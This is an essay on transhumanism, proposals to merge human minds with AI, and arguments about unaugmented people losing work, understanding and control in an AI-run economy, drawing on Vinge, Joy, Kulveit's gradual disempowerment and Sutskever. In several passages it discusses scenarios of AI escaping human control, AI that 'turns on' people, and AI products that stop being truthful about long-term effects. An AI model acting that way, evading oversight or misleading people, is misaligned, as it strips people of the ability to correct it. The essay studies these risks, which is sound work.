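# Transhumanism, merging with machines, and the place of unaugmented people in a world run by AI

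## Transhumanism and the meanings of merging

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Its supporters hope to slow or end ageing, strengthen memory and reasoning, and give people more control over their bodies and moods. The word also refers to a movement of philosophers, engineers and enthusiasts that formed in California in the late 1980s and spread to Europe during the 1990s.

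Some transhumanists go further and propose that people merge with machines, joining a human mind to a computer so closely that the two work as one. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has strengthened the case for merging. If AI systems come to make most of the decisions that run the economy and the state, unaugmented people may have little influence, and merging may seem like a way to keep some. Among others who take this prospect seriously, some would accept machines as humanity's successors, some look for a good life that does not depend on anyone needing their work, and some would refuse both merging and rule by AI. Much of the confusion between these groups arises because writers use "merging" for anything from a habit to the end of the biological body.

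### What transhumanists believe

The philosopher Max More set out transhumanism under that name in 1990. As he recounts in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he defined it as philosophies of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. A later definition, which members of the movement wrote together for a list of frequently asked questions, is easier to work with. It describes transhumanists as believing that it is possible and desirable to use reason to deeply improve the human condition, above all through widely available technologies that would end ageing and greatly increase people's mental and physical abilities.

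The possibility of radical enhancement is a matter of science and engineering and its desirability is a matter of ethics, so a person can accept either without the other. Someone who expects radical enhancement but dreads it is not a transhumanist. More also describes transhumanism as a field that studies the promises and dangers of enhancement. Thomas (2024) objects in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a critical history, that More underplays the faith involved, since anyone who studied the matter and found the dangers greater than the benefits would have left the ideology behind. This objection seems right, because transhumanists disagree about how large the dangers are but agree that the project is worth pursuing.

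In *What Is Transhumanism?*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) wrote that nearly all political thinking treats the human condition as a constant. Governments can redistribute wealth and inventors can improve tools, but human nature stays the same. He considered transhumanism new because it drops this assumption. If human nature can change, the change could eventually produce a "posthuman", a being so different in ability from present humans that it no longer counts as human. More's posthumans would be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, think far better than people do now, and choose their own bodily form.

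Transhumanism does not require putting a machine inside the head. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, lists embryo screening, genetic engineering, anti-ageing medicine and drugs for memory and mood among its means, and says that it does not depend on superintelligence or on moving minds into computers. A transhumanist's view of AI strongly influences which means they favour. Thomas describes one camp that expects digital intelligence to leave humans far behind, some of whose members see fusion with computers as humanity's only hope of survival. Another camp regards AI as a tool that will not exceed the many-sided intelligence of people, and favours genetic engineering and drugs. The call to merge therefore rests on a forecast about AI that a transhumanist can reject.

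### The other posthumanism

Scholars in the humanities use "posthumanism" for something else. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, traces academic posthumanism to postmodern philosophy and to feminist literary critics of the 1990s. It criticizes the idea of "the human" itself. Ferrando argues that Western thinkers placed humans above animals on a scale of being and used the same scale to rank human beings against one another, so that women, enslaved people and many others counted as less than fully human. Posthumanists want to dismantle that scale rather than move people further up it or put machines at the top.

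Transhumanists and posthumanists both think that human nature can change and that humans and their tools have shaped each other from the start. They differ on subjects such as space travel. Posthumanists can discuss human migration into space, but with their roots in postcolonial thought they cannot support "colonising" it, a word transhumanists use freely. Ferrando calls transhumanism "ultra-humanism" because it combines humanism's old confidence in reason and progress with better technology. The label fits people who want healthier, cleverer humans. But the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) points out in *Transhumanism* that transhumanists also forecast that machine intelligence will make humans obsolete. The label fits less well there, because that forecast breaks with humanism too.

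### From Huxley to the World Transhumanist Association

The term's earlier history has little to do with computers. Julian Huxley (1957), in the essay *Transhumanism*, compared humanity to someone made managing director of the business of evolution without being asked whether he wanted the job. Huxley was a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. He also supported eugenics, and critics say the whole transhumanist movement descends from it. He wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself" through education, handsome towns, a policy to restrain population growth and "techniques of spiritual development". He did not mention machines as part of the change. According to More, the modern movement had coined the word again years before Huxley's use of it came to light.

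Machines entered transhumanist thought through the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom and Thomas both omit this important condition when they quote the passage.

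Transhumanism became an organized movement in California, where More, who had moved there from Britain, and the lawyer Tom Bell, writing as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. They meant the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. An email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a series of conferences from 1994. The early Extropians were optimists and mostly libertarians, and their founding principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", though More later replaced the second with "open society". Bostrom thinks the email list mattered more than the conferences, because it let scattered enthusiasts for life extension, space settlement, AI and freezing the dead find one another and argue.

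In March 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The essay joined Good's intelligence explosion to the idea of merging with machines (Vinge, 1993). It predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the machine Good described would not be a tool of humans, just as humans are not the tools of rabbits. He also did not expect laws to prevent such machines, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only lets another get there first.

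Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from either AI or what he called intelligence amplification, which uses computer networks and interfaces to make people smarter. He expected amplification to be easier because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. The projects he proposed ranged from chess tournaments for human-computer teams to electrodes in the brain.

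Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was also safer, but admitted he could not. An informal reviewer of the essay had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped humans, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified person. The best outcome he could imagine had humans becoming their own successors. He hoped that people who stayed unaltered would receive "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. This early statement is unusually frank about what advocates of merging can offer those who decline, which is good treatment at the discretion of others.

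Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly, as Bostrom tells it, to free the subject from the "cultishness" that critics saw in its earlier gatherings. An international group of 22 people, including More and Bostrom, drafted its manifesto, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). The association later renamed itself Humanity+, and the version of the Declaration that its board adopted in 2009 begins with the hope of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. Its third point warns that "not all change is progress" and that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity loses most or all of what it holds valuable.

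### How a small movement reached the AI companies and AI safety

In 2005 the World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members. Its influence came less from its size than from the people who had been on the Extropians' email list in the 1990s. Regular or notable contributors to the list included Bostrom, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and a self-taught young man named Eliezer Yudkowsky. Several of them later built the institutions of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

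Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Bostrom ran Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. Sandberg also worked there, as did Eric Drexler, whose writing on nanotechnology had been a staple of Extropian discussion. According to More, transhumanists' preoccupation with errors of reasoning shows most clearly on the blogs *Overcoming Bias* and *Less Wrong*, long the meeting places of people worried about AI. Transhumanism also shaped the concept of existential risk, which came to cover an outcome that a person with no transhumanist sympathies would hardly count as a catastrophe. Farman notes that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a future in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.

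Transhumanism reached the AI companies through Silicon Valley. Google hired Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting when machines would overtake human minds, as a director of engineering, and set up Calico, a company that researches how to extend life. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, funded projects on defeating death and on mapping and uploading brains. Farman also counts Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later the brain-implant company Neuralink, among those who have espoused transhumanism. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky got many people interested in building general AI, helped the London laboratory DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent much of the intervening time warning against such projects.

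These links show where many of the people and ideas came from, but they are weaker evidence of the companies' goals. Thomas, who calls transhumanism an ideology of tech billionaires, relies on the writer Elise Bohan for the claim that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are transhumanists. Bohan is a transhumanist herself, so she has reason to apply the label broadly.

The label has become awkward. More, Pearce and the artist Natasha Vita-More helped to build the movement under that name, and Humanity+ remains its central organisation. There are Mormon and Christian transhumanist associations, and Zoltan Istvan ran for US president as a transhumanist in 2016. But Thomas reports that Kurzweil rejects the label, as does Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner against ageing, and that Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes, once officers of the association, have grown ambivalent about it. He suggests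 that this is because of the movement's reputation as a club of white male techno-utopians and publicity about its links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Thomas calls anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement a transhumanist, whatever they call themselves. That is sensible for sorting arguments, but it doesn't establish who belongs to the movement.

### Four degrees of merging

Writers apply the word "merging" to at least four different things, which vary in how much of a person's own brain stays in place.

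In its loosest sense, merging with machines means relying heavily on outside tools. Phones, search engines, chatbots and AI agents leave the body as it was and change the brain only as any habit does, by building some skills and letting others lapse. They change how much a person can get done, but only while the tools are within reach. Vinge guessed in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

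A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a closer connection. It reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both, using either implanted electrodes or a device that needs no surgery. The brain remains, but it gains a channel to the machine that bypasses hands, eyes and ears. A read-only interface would let someone control a computer without moving. If the interface also writes signals, it could alter what the person perceives and, in the most ambitious proposals, what comes to mind.

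Vinge thought a link of 100 bits per second between a brain and a computer would be very useful to stroke patients, and it might not matter much exactly which neurons it touched, because brains learn. Tapping the optic nerve might yield a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and placed an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. He thought that implanting a grid of receivers in an adult brain would not be enough, and wondered whether the grid would have to be there while the embryo's brain was forming.

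Gradual replacement would swap a person's neurons, a few at a time, for synthetic parts that did the same job. Max More thinks the same mind and personality might persist throughout. Like most transhumanists, he is a functionalist. He holds that a mental state such as a belief consists in its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, so any material that can play that role will do. If functionalism is true, the patient need not notice any change along the way, and ends up with a brain that engineers can repair, speed up or extend. If it is false, the patient's mind might fade away while their behaviour stayed the same.

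Uploading, or brain emulation, would replace the biological brain with software. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed machines as humanity's heirs, was an early advocate. Bostrom describes how it might be done. Technicians would first scan a particular brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and passing them under automated microscopes. They would use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, combine it with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. If it worked, the original mind, including its memories and personality, would exist as software in a robot body or a virtual world, and could be copied. Bostrom says that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived.

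An exact emulation of an ordinary brain has an ordinary mind, so the four do not form a ranking of ability with uploads at the top. Running the emulation faster would help, and Vinge called the result "weak superhumanity", but he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy living would ever add up to a human insight. A person could become entirely software and still be far less capable than the AI systems of the day, and get less done than a neighbour with a laptop and access to a strong AI. Uploading turns a human into a program, and joining that program to an AI would be a further step.

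Advocates and critics both group different degrees of merging together. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Altman counted close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging, along with electrodes in the brain. Vinge classed both office networks and neural implants as amplification. Thomas, a critic, writes that humans and machines have been fusing for some time and points to largely automated financial systems.

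Arguments often depend on sliding from one meaning of "merging" to another. Farman reports that transhumanists ask how anyone can coherently accept hearing aids and reject neural implants. The question is fair in that no sharp line separates neighbouring cases, but distant cases may still differ, and evidence about one degree of merging seldom applies to another. The usefulness of chatbots is not evidence about whether a person would survive having their brain sliced for uploading, and doubts about uploading are no reason to refuse an implant that lets a paralysed patient type.

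### Who counts as unaugmented

More than a billion people now use AI, which raises the question of whether they are still unaugmented. On a loose enough standard, hardly anyone is. In 1989 the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, also known as FM-2030, published a book that helped readers work out how "transhuman" they already were. The signs included prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, frequent travel and a lack of religious belief. Bostrom remarked that nobody ever explained why someone who has had a nose job and flies often is closer to posthumanity than other people. Thomas accepts a more serious version, that humans are in a sense already transhuman, because average life expectancy has doubled in a few centuries and easy access to knowledge has made present lives unlike those of people before farming.

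The loose standard defines away the question people are worried about. If everyone with a phone counts as augmented, then no one is at risk of staying behind, but people will still have the same worry and describe it in other words. Thomas reports that Bostrom has proposed a stricter test, under which a human is transhuman only if they have at least one capacity that significantly exceeds anything current humans can do.

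A workable definition of augmentation, close to that test, is a lasting change to a person's body or brain that raises abilities above the ordinary human range. An unaugmented person is a biological human without such a change, however much AI that person uses through screens, speech and other outside tools. A patient whose implant restores lost speech is also unaugmented, because the device only brings the patient back towards the ordinary range. This boundary can shift as what counts as ordinary changes. Vaccination is a lasting change that gives a resistance most people in history lacked, and it seems ordinary now mainly because so many people have had it. If brain implants that improved memory became as common as vaccines, the ordinary range would rise again, and people without implants would fall below it even though their own abilities had not changed.

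Nearly everyone alive in December 2026 is unaugmented in this sense, including the heaviest users of AI. A model may help them write faster, code better and know more, but it runs in a data centre that somebody else owns, and they lose the added ability when their account closes.

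## Why a world run by AI might not need unaugmented people

Ilya Sutskever thinks an unaugmented person's position would not be safe even if the account never closed and the AI behind it were loyal to its user. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what it would look like for AI to go well. He replied with a short argument for merging with AI, though he said he did not like its conclusion.

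### The owner who only reads reports

Sutskever thought things could go well for quite some time if the first superintelligent systems cared about humanity, or about all beings that can feel. Everyone could have a "universal high income". He did not think this settled the matter, because governments and political structures have a "shelf life", after which they stop working and others replace them. A promised income lasts only as long as the structure that guarantees it, so people who depend on it need some way to renew the promise when that structure fails.

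He then imagined that every person had an AI that did their bidding. The AI would earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's needs in politics and write a little report on what it had done. The owner would answer, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever granted that this would be good if it could last indefinitely. But he said "the person is no longer a participant" and called that a precarious place to be.

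Sutskever's solution is for people to become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++", a far more powerful successor to Neuralink's brain implants. The AI's understanding would pass to the person "wholesale", and the person would be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. Sutskever told Patel twice that he disliked this answer. He did not explain why, or how such a device might work.

The owner in Sutskever's story is rich, has a loyal agent and can in principle give it new orders at any time. But the owner doesn't understand what the agent is doing, and so can't tell a good report from a bad one. Sutskever therefore proposes a way for people to understand what their agents are doing, rather than a higher income or a stronger legal right, which might seem more obvious remedies.

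### Three losses

The full argument for merging needs more steps than Sutskever gave it. One way to set it out is this:

1. AI systems will do nearly all the work that the economy and the state depend on, because they will do it better or more cheaply than people.
2. Unaugmented people will not understand most of what these systems are doing.
3. AI systems will make most of the important decisions, because organisations that leave decisions to AI will outcompete those that do not.
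4. Economies, cultures and states have served people largely because they needed people to work, understand and decide.
5. Unaugmented people will therefore depend on institutions that no longer need them, and will have little power to protect themselves if those institutions neglect them.
6. People who merged closely enough with AI would keep a real share in the work, the understanding or the decisions.
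7. Unaugmented people therefore have a strong reason to merge.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a world that AI runs, understands and controls. People could lose any one of these roles and keep the others. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced human operators, but engineers knew how the exchanges worked and telephone companies decided where to install them. People made aspirin and chose when to take it for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. A delivery driver may do all the driving and know the streets better than the dispatch software, yet take every instruction from it.

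Most shareholders already understand little of what their companies do from day to day, but they can usually find a manager or an analyst who does. Premise 2 is more worrying because there might be no human who understands, and an owner who wanted a second opinion would have to ask another AI.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control, at the scale of humanity, as people's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future they live in. By this definition, people could delegate almost everything to AI systems and stay in control, provided they could still change what those systems were working towards. They could also lose control without any single failure, through a long series of local decisions to delegate that each made sense at the time.

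A remedy for one of these losses may do nothing for the others. A law that reserved jobs for humans would give them work but no say in how the world developed. A popular vote on what AI systems should aim for might preserve control even if nobody worked. Sutskever's implant would restore understanding, but someone could understand a decision perfectly and still be unable to change it.

### How institutions could stop needing people

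In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that would support premise 4. They argue that economies, states and cultures have continued to broadly serve human interests only because they could not thrive without human participation. In their scenario, AI becomes more competitive than humans in most roles, including decision-making, art and companionship, and organisations that keep humans in those roles lose ground to those that replace them. This requires neither an AI that seeks power nor a sudden leap in ability.

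Businesses have had to pay people and keep them fit to work because nothing else could do the work. AI would remove that need. It would also take over decisions about investment and production, so people would lose their influence over the economy as well as their jobs. Production could keep growing while less and less of it served any human purpose. People might still receive income from property or public payments, but economic growth would no longer depend on how they fared.

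Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. Beliefs that made their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of the scenario but thinks this point is right and important. If AI writes most stories and supplies the companions people discuss them with, ideas that harm people can spread without that check.

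People might not notice that they are losing influence over their culture. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power, but a cultural loss is hidden from them because culture shapes what they find meaningful and worth defending. A shift in culture can therefore feel like a change in what they want. This is plausible but very hard to test, because the theory predicts that people will be content whether or not anything has gone wrong. Past changes that most people now welcome, such as the spread of the belief that slavery is wrong, also altered the standards by which people judged them. Calling a cultural change disempowering therefore requires evidence beyond AI's role in causing it, such as signs that people can no longer argue against it or opt out of it.

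States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to give its citizens a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, then how to write them, and eventually what the law is. The politicians would keep their offices and formal authority, while officials would come to see human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk.

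In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo argues that institutions that treat human deliberation as a bottleneck hand more decisions to AI. People who make fewer decisions lose the skill of making them, which makes it reasonable to delegate still more, until nobody can contest what the systems decide. In this sequence people give up control before they lose understanding, whereas Sutskever's report-reader loses understanding first. That owner still has the right to decide but no longer knows enough to use it.

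Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. Voters might try to use the state to protect human jobs. But the companies that gained from replacing people would have more money every year to spend on lobbying and swaying public opinion, and each victory would make them richer. States could also use AI to influence what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could happen even if each AI system did what its designers intended, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They think it could even lead to human extinction, because other activities would compete for the resources people need to flourish.

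These arguments describe which way the incentives point, but their strength is less clear. Davidson complains that the discussion is too abstract to judge it. He asks for examples of a strong incentive to do something that would plainly hurt people, such as no longer growing food, and says that the pressures do not seem strong when he tries to think of concrete cases.

### Doubts about the starting point

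Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that present institutions broadly produce what people want, though they grant that these institutions are often unjust. Some critics think even this is too generous. They cite the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, whose 2014 study examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. American governments needed their citizens' labour throughout that period, but this apparently did not give ordinary people much influence over policy. Other critics add that corporations and bureaucracies were taking decisions away from ordinary people long before AI.

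If these critics are right, there is less human control to lose than the scenario supposes, but the institutions that would have to notice and correct the problem are also weaker than it supposes. Being needed may also protect people from being starved or killed, which is more basic than having influence. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their own citizens, and attributed this to the citizens' economic usefulness. Usefulness cannot be the whole explanation, because there are horrifying exceptions and governments also support many people who will never work again. But premise 4 requires only that usefulness has been one important protection.

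Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, has a different complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main actor and society as something it acts on. In their scenario, as he reads it, every feedback loop makes the danger worse and people move towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although the history of technology is full of conflict over who may use an invention and for what. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote about military technology that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

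How people interpret AI matters here as much as what it does. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly set off a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He concludes that the future probably has more branches and reversals than a steady slide would.

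If the criticism is right, a quiet, unopposed decline is less likely, but the opponents of AI might still lose. Conflict can also speed up a technology. Jedlička's own history of weapons includes the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to spend heavily on science with military uses. A country that expected a struggle over AI might automate its army and ministries sooner.

### All people, or all but a few

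Davidson also doubts that every human would lose power, though he accepts that most people could lose their influence once nobody needs their labour. Some people would still own the companies and hold the high offices, and if their AI systems were loyal and truthful, those systems would warn them that they were about to lose control. There are only a few leading AI companies and states, so he thinks the people in charge could agree to stop in time. He guesses that a future in which every human loses power, despite AI that faithfully serves its users, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

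Kulveit replied that formal power often stops being real power. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the money, whereas the present King has almost no say. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside a government to serve the institution rather than the person at its head, in which case the humans would end up approving whatever the systems produced. If the systems served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens to resist that.

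Another participant objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he too defied Parliament. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. The parallel with AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is close to the sudden catastrophe that gradual disempowerment was meant to replace. The participant conceded that ideas also played a part, since the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire and some aristocrats came to believe that they should have less power. This history shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they won't notice the loss.

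Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was attacking, and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In his scenario, people who hand more over to AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Companies stop offering AI that is truthful about the long-term effects, because its warnings make them look bad. Those who see the problem become a shrinking minority, and others treat their warnings as an attack. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might knowingly agree to let their AI take over later in exchange for a century of wealth and power first.

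This dispute matters less to someone who owns little and holds no office, because Kulveit and Davidson both describe futures in which most people have lost their influence. They disagree about whether a few humans would keep theirs, and therefore about what might help everyone else. If a few humans held the power, the rest would need political means of making them share it, and implants might be irrelevant.

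### The same argument in 2000

Both futures appear in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* by Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy described reading part of a forthcoming book by Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that humans would become nearly immortal by joining with robotic technology. The passage in the book that troubled Joy most turned out to come from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

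Kaczynski imagined a world where machines could do everything better than people and therefore did all the work. In the first of two outcomes he considered, people let the machines make all the decisions. They would accept machine decisions because these brought better results, until the decisions needed to keep society going became too complex for any human to make. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". This could happen without people deliberately surrendering power or machines seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same process, though they say much more about the competition that drives it.

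In Kaczynski's other possibility, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines, as Davidson expects, and no longer has any use for everyone else. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, and a gentler one might persuade people to have fewer children until they died out. A kind elite would give everyone food, healthy surroundings and a harmless hobby, and would treat anyone who was still dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought these last people might be happy but would have "been reduced to the status of domestic animals".

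Joy also quoted Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the two American continents, mammals from the north drove most of the marsupials to extinction within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He added that taxes on the robots might support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

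Joy's greatest fear was that a small group with the right knowledge could release something nobody could stop, because robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might all copy themselves. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any such accident or attack, even if every machine worked as its makers intended and every buyer was satisfied.

Joy took no comfort in merging, because he thought people who moved their minds into machines would probably no longer be themselves, or even human. When he raised Kurzweil's vision with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis found this reassuring, and Davidson likewise thinks gradual change gives people time to understand the problem and respond. But Kulveit and colleagues see gradual change as part of the danger, because each step weakens people's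 ability to respond to the next.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop technologies that are too dangerous. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the international ban of 1972. He admitted that compliance with limits on robotics would be harder to check, because companies would be developing robots for commercial use. Competition between countries, which made Vinge doubt such bans, would also make it harder to relinquish AI. That pressure was weaker for biological weapons, because a country that gave them up lost little it wanted in peacetime.

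### Unnecessary people and harmed people

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human survival and meaningful human agency as separate things to assess. If AI came to run, understand and control the world, people could be numerous and prosperous yet have permanently lost any practical way to contest or replace the systems that governed them. Whether that loss would be a harm in itself depends on how much it matters to have a say in one's own future. Someone who cares mostly about health, safety and comfort might reasonably accept it.

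It might even be a good exchange. Davidson argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to better motivated and more capable AI. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But adults do not normally stay in charge of a child for life, and a good guardian answers to other adults. His argument also depends on strong evidence that the AI serves people's interests, which would be hard for people to judge once they could no longer understand what it was doing.

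Economic growth can benefit people whose share of power is shrinking. European aristocrats lost much of their political influence as industry grew, yet many lived longer and more comfortably than their ancestors had. However, they owned land that other people wanted, and they lived under laws made by other humans. Chimpanzees had no legal protection as they lost ground to humans, a more capable species.

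Premise 5 therefore establishes a risk, which is all Sutskever claimed with the word "precarious". People who aren't needed depend on someone else's goodwill. They may live very well while it lasts, but they have little protection if it fails. His remark about shelf lives is a reason to expect that goodwill to fail eventually, since every political arrangement changes over a long enough period. But a change could also return power to people, and he gave no reason to think that changes would usually hurt them.

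The step from this risk to merging is even weaker. Premise 6 assumes that engineers can build a device that carries an AI's understanding into a human brain, that the brain can hold it, and that the merged person could act on it. The competition that removed unaugmented people from their roles would also continue after merging. If a hybrid of human and AI worked no better than the AI alone, organisations would have the same reason to drop the human part as they had to drop unaugmented staff.

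A hybrid might also stay competitive by deferring to its machine half. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots in practice, warns that if teams of humans and AI outperform people working alone but produce work that departs from human values, more and more of the economy and culture may drift away from those values, even while every team still includes humans. The warning applies equally well to implants, which could make the drift harder to detect because the person would experience the machine's conclusions as their own.

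## The case for augmenting people

Sutskever came to merging reluctantly, but others argue for augmentation with conviction, and for two different reasons. Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk want people to merge with AI to keep pace with it, and Sam Altman wanted the same in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks keeping pace is hopeless. He wants to raise human intelligence while the world holds off on building superintelligence, so that wiser people can decide whether and how to build it. Brain-computer interfaces could serve either plan, but only Yudkowsky's would require AI companies to stop developing their most powerful systems.

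### Kurzweil's two dates

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast that humans and computers would merge around 2045. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that Stanford had organised a 1,000-person conference to discuss the 1999 prediction, and that the attendees had expected human-level AI to take a century.

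His reasoning starts from the exponential improvement of computing. He told Science Friday in 2024 that this had lasted 81 years, continuing as engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. He thinks economists wrongly expect progress to be linear (1, 2, 3, 4) when it is exponential (1, 2, 4, 8). He expects nanotechnology to connect brains to computers. According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, microscopic robots called nanobots would make the connection.

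Kurzweil says of AI, "We're going to merge with it," in a 2026 quotation in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil*, and adds that people won't be able to tell where an idea comes from. If he is right, the fear that AI will outgrow people wrongly assumes that they will remain separate from it, because AI's gains will also be theirs.

He has since become more confident about AI but has not moved up his date for the merger. In 2024 he told Science Friday that AI would probably reach AGI before 2029, but he kept 2045 for the merger. In a 2026 podcast, summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he still predicted 2029 and doubted that people would be convinced in 2026. He sets a high standard, which is expert-level performance in thousands of fields. Altman and Musk both said in July 2026 that the singularity had already begun, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity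 is already here*.

If both dates are right, AI will match human experts sixteen years before people merge with it, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that merging will preserve human influence. Companies and governments would have no reason to wait, and the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be far advanced by 2045. Kurzweil himself describes the singularity as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

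The evidence for Kurzweil's 2029 prediction also gives little support to his prediction for 2045. Computers have improved exponentially for decades, but a brain interface also depends on surgery, safety and an understanding of how brains store knowledge. Kurzweil would reply that powerful AI will speed up this research. It might, but then people would depend on AI they had not merged with to make the merger possible.

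### Musk and the slow link

Musk explained his reasons for founding Neuralink to the blogger Tim Urban, who published them in 2017 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Two years earlier he had told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI. By 2017 he had concluded that his warnings were having no effect and that he would have to help develop AI in a good way. He feared that a small group would monopolise AI, or that AI would escape human control. He had co-founded OpenAI partly to prevent a monopoly by spreading the technology widely, and he intended Neuralink to address the loss of control.

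Musk argues that people are already part machine because their phones and computers give them extra abilities. A brain interface would, in a sense, just move those devices inside the head. He thinks the main weakness is the slow connection between person and device, particularly from the person to the device, because people type on their phones with two slow thumbs. If communicating with people is too slow, he argues, an AI will "just go by itself", and the more separate it becomes, the more likely it is to turn on people.

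Musk was still making this argument on Chinese state television in September 2026. According to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a report on the interview in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, he said that humans communicate at no more than about 100 bits per second and computers at trillions. He said that even a friendly AI would find talking to a person like talking to a tree, and that anything that sped up human communication would improve alignment, the match between what AI does and what people want.

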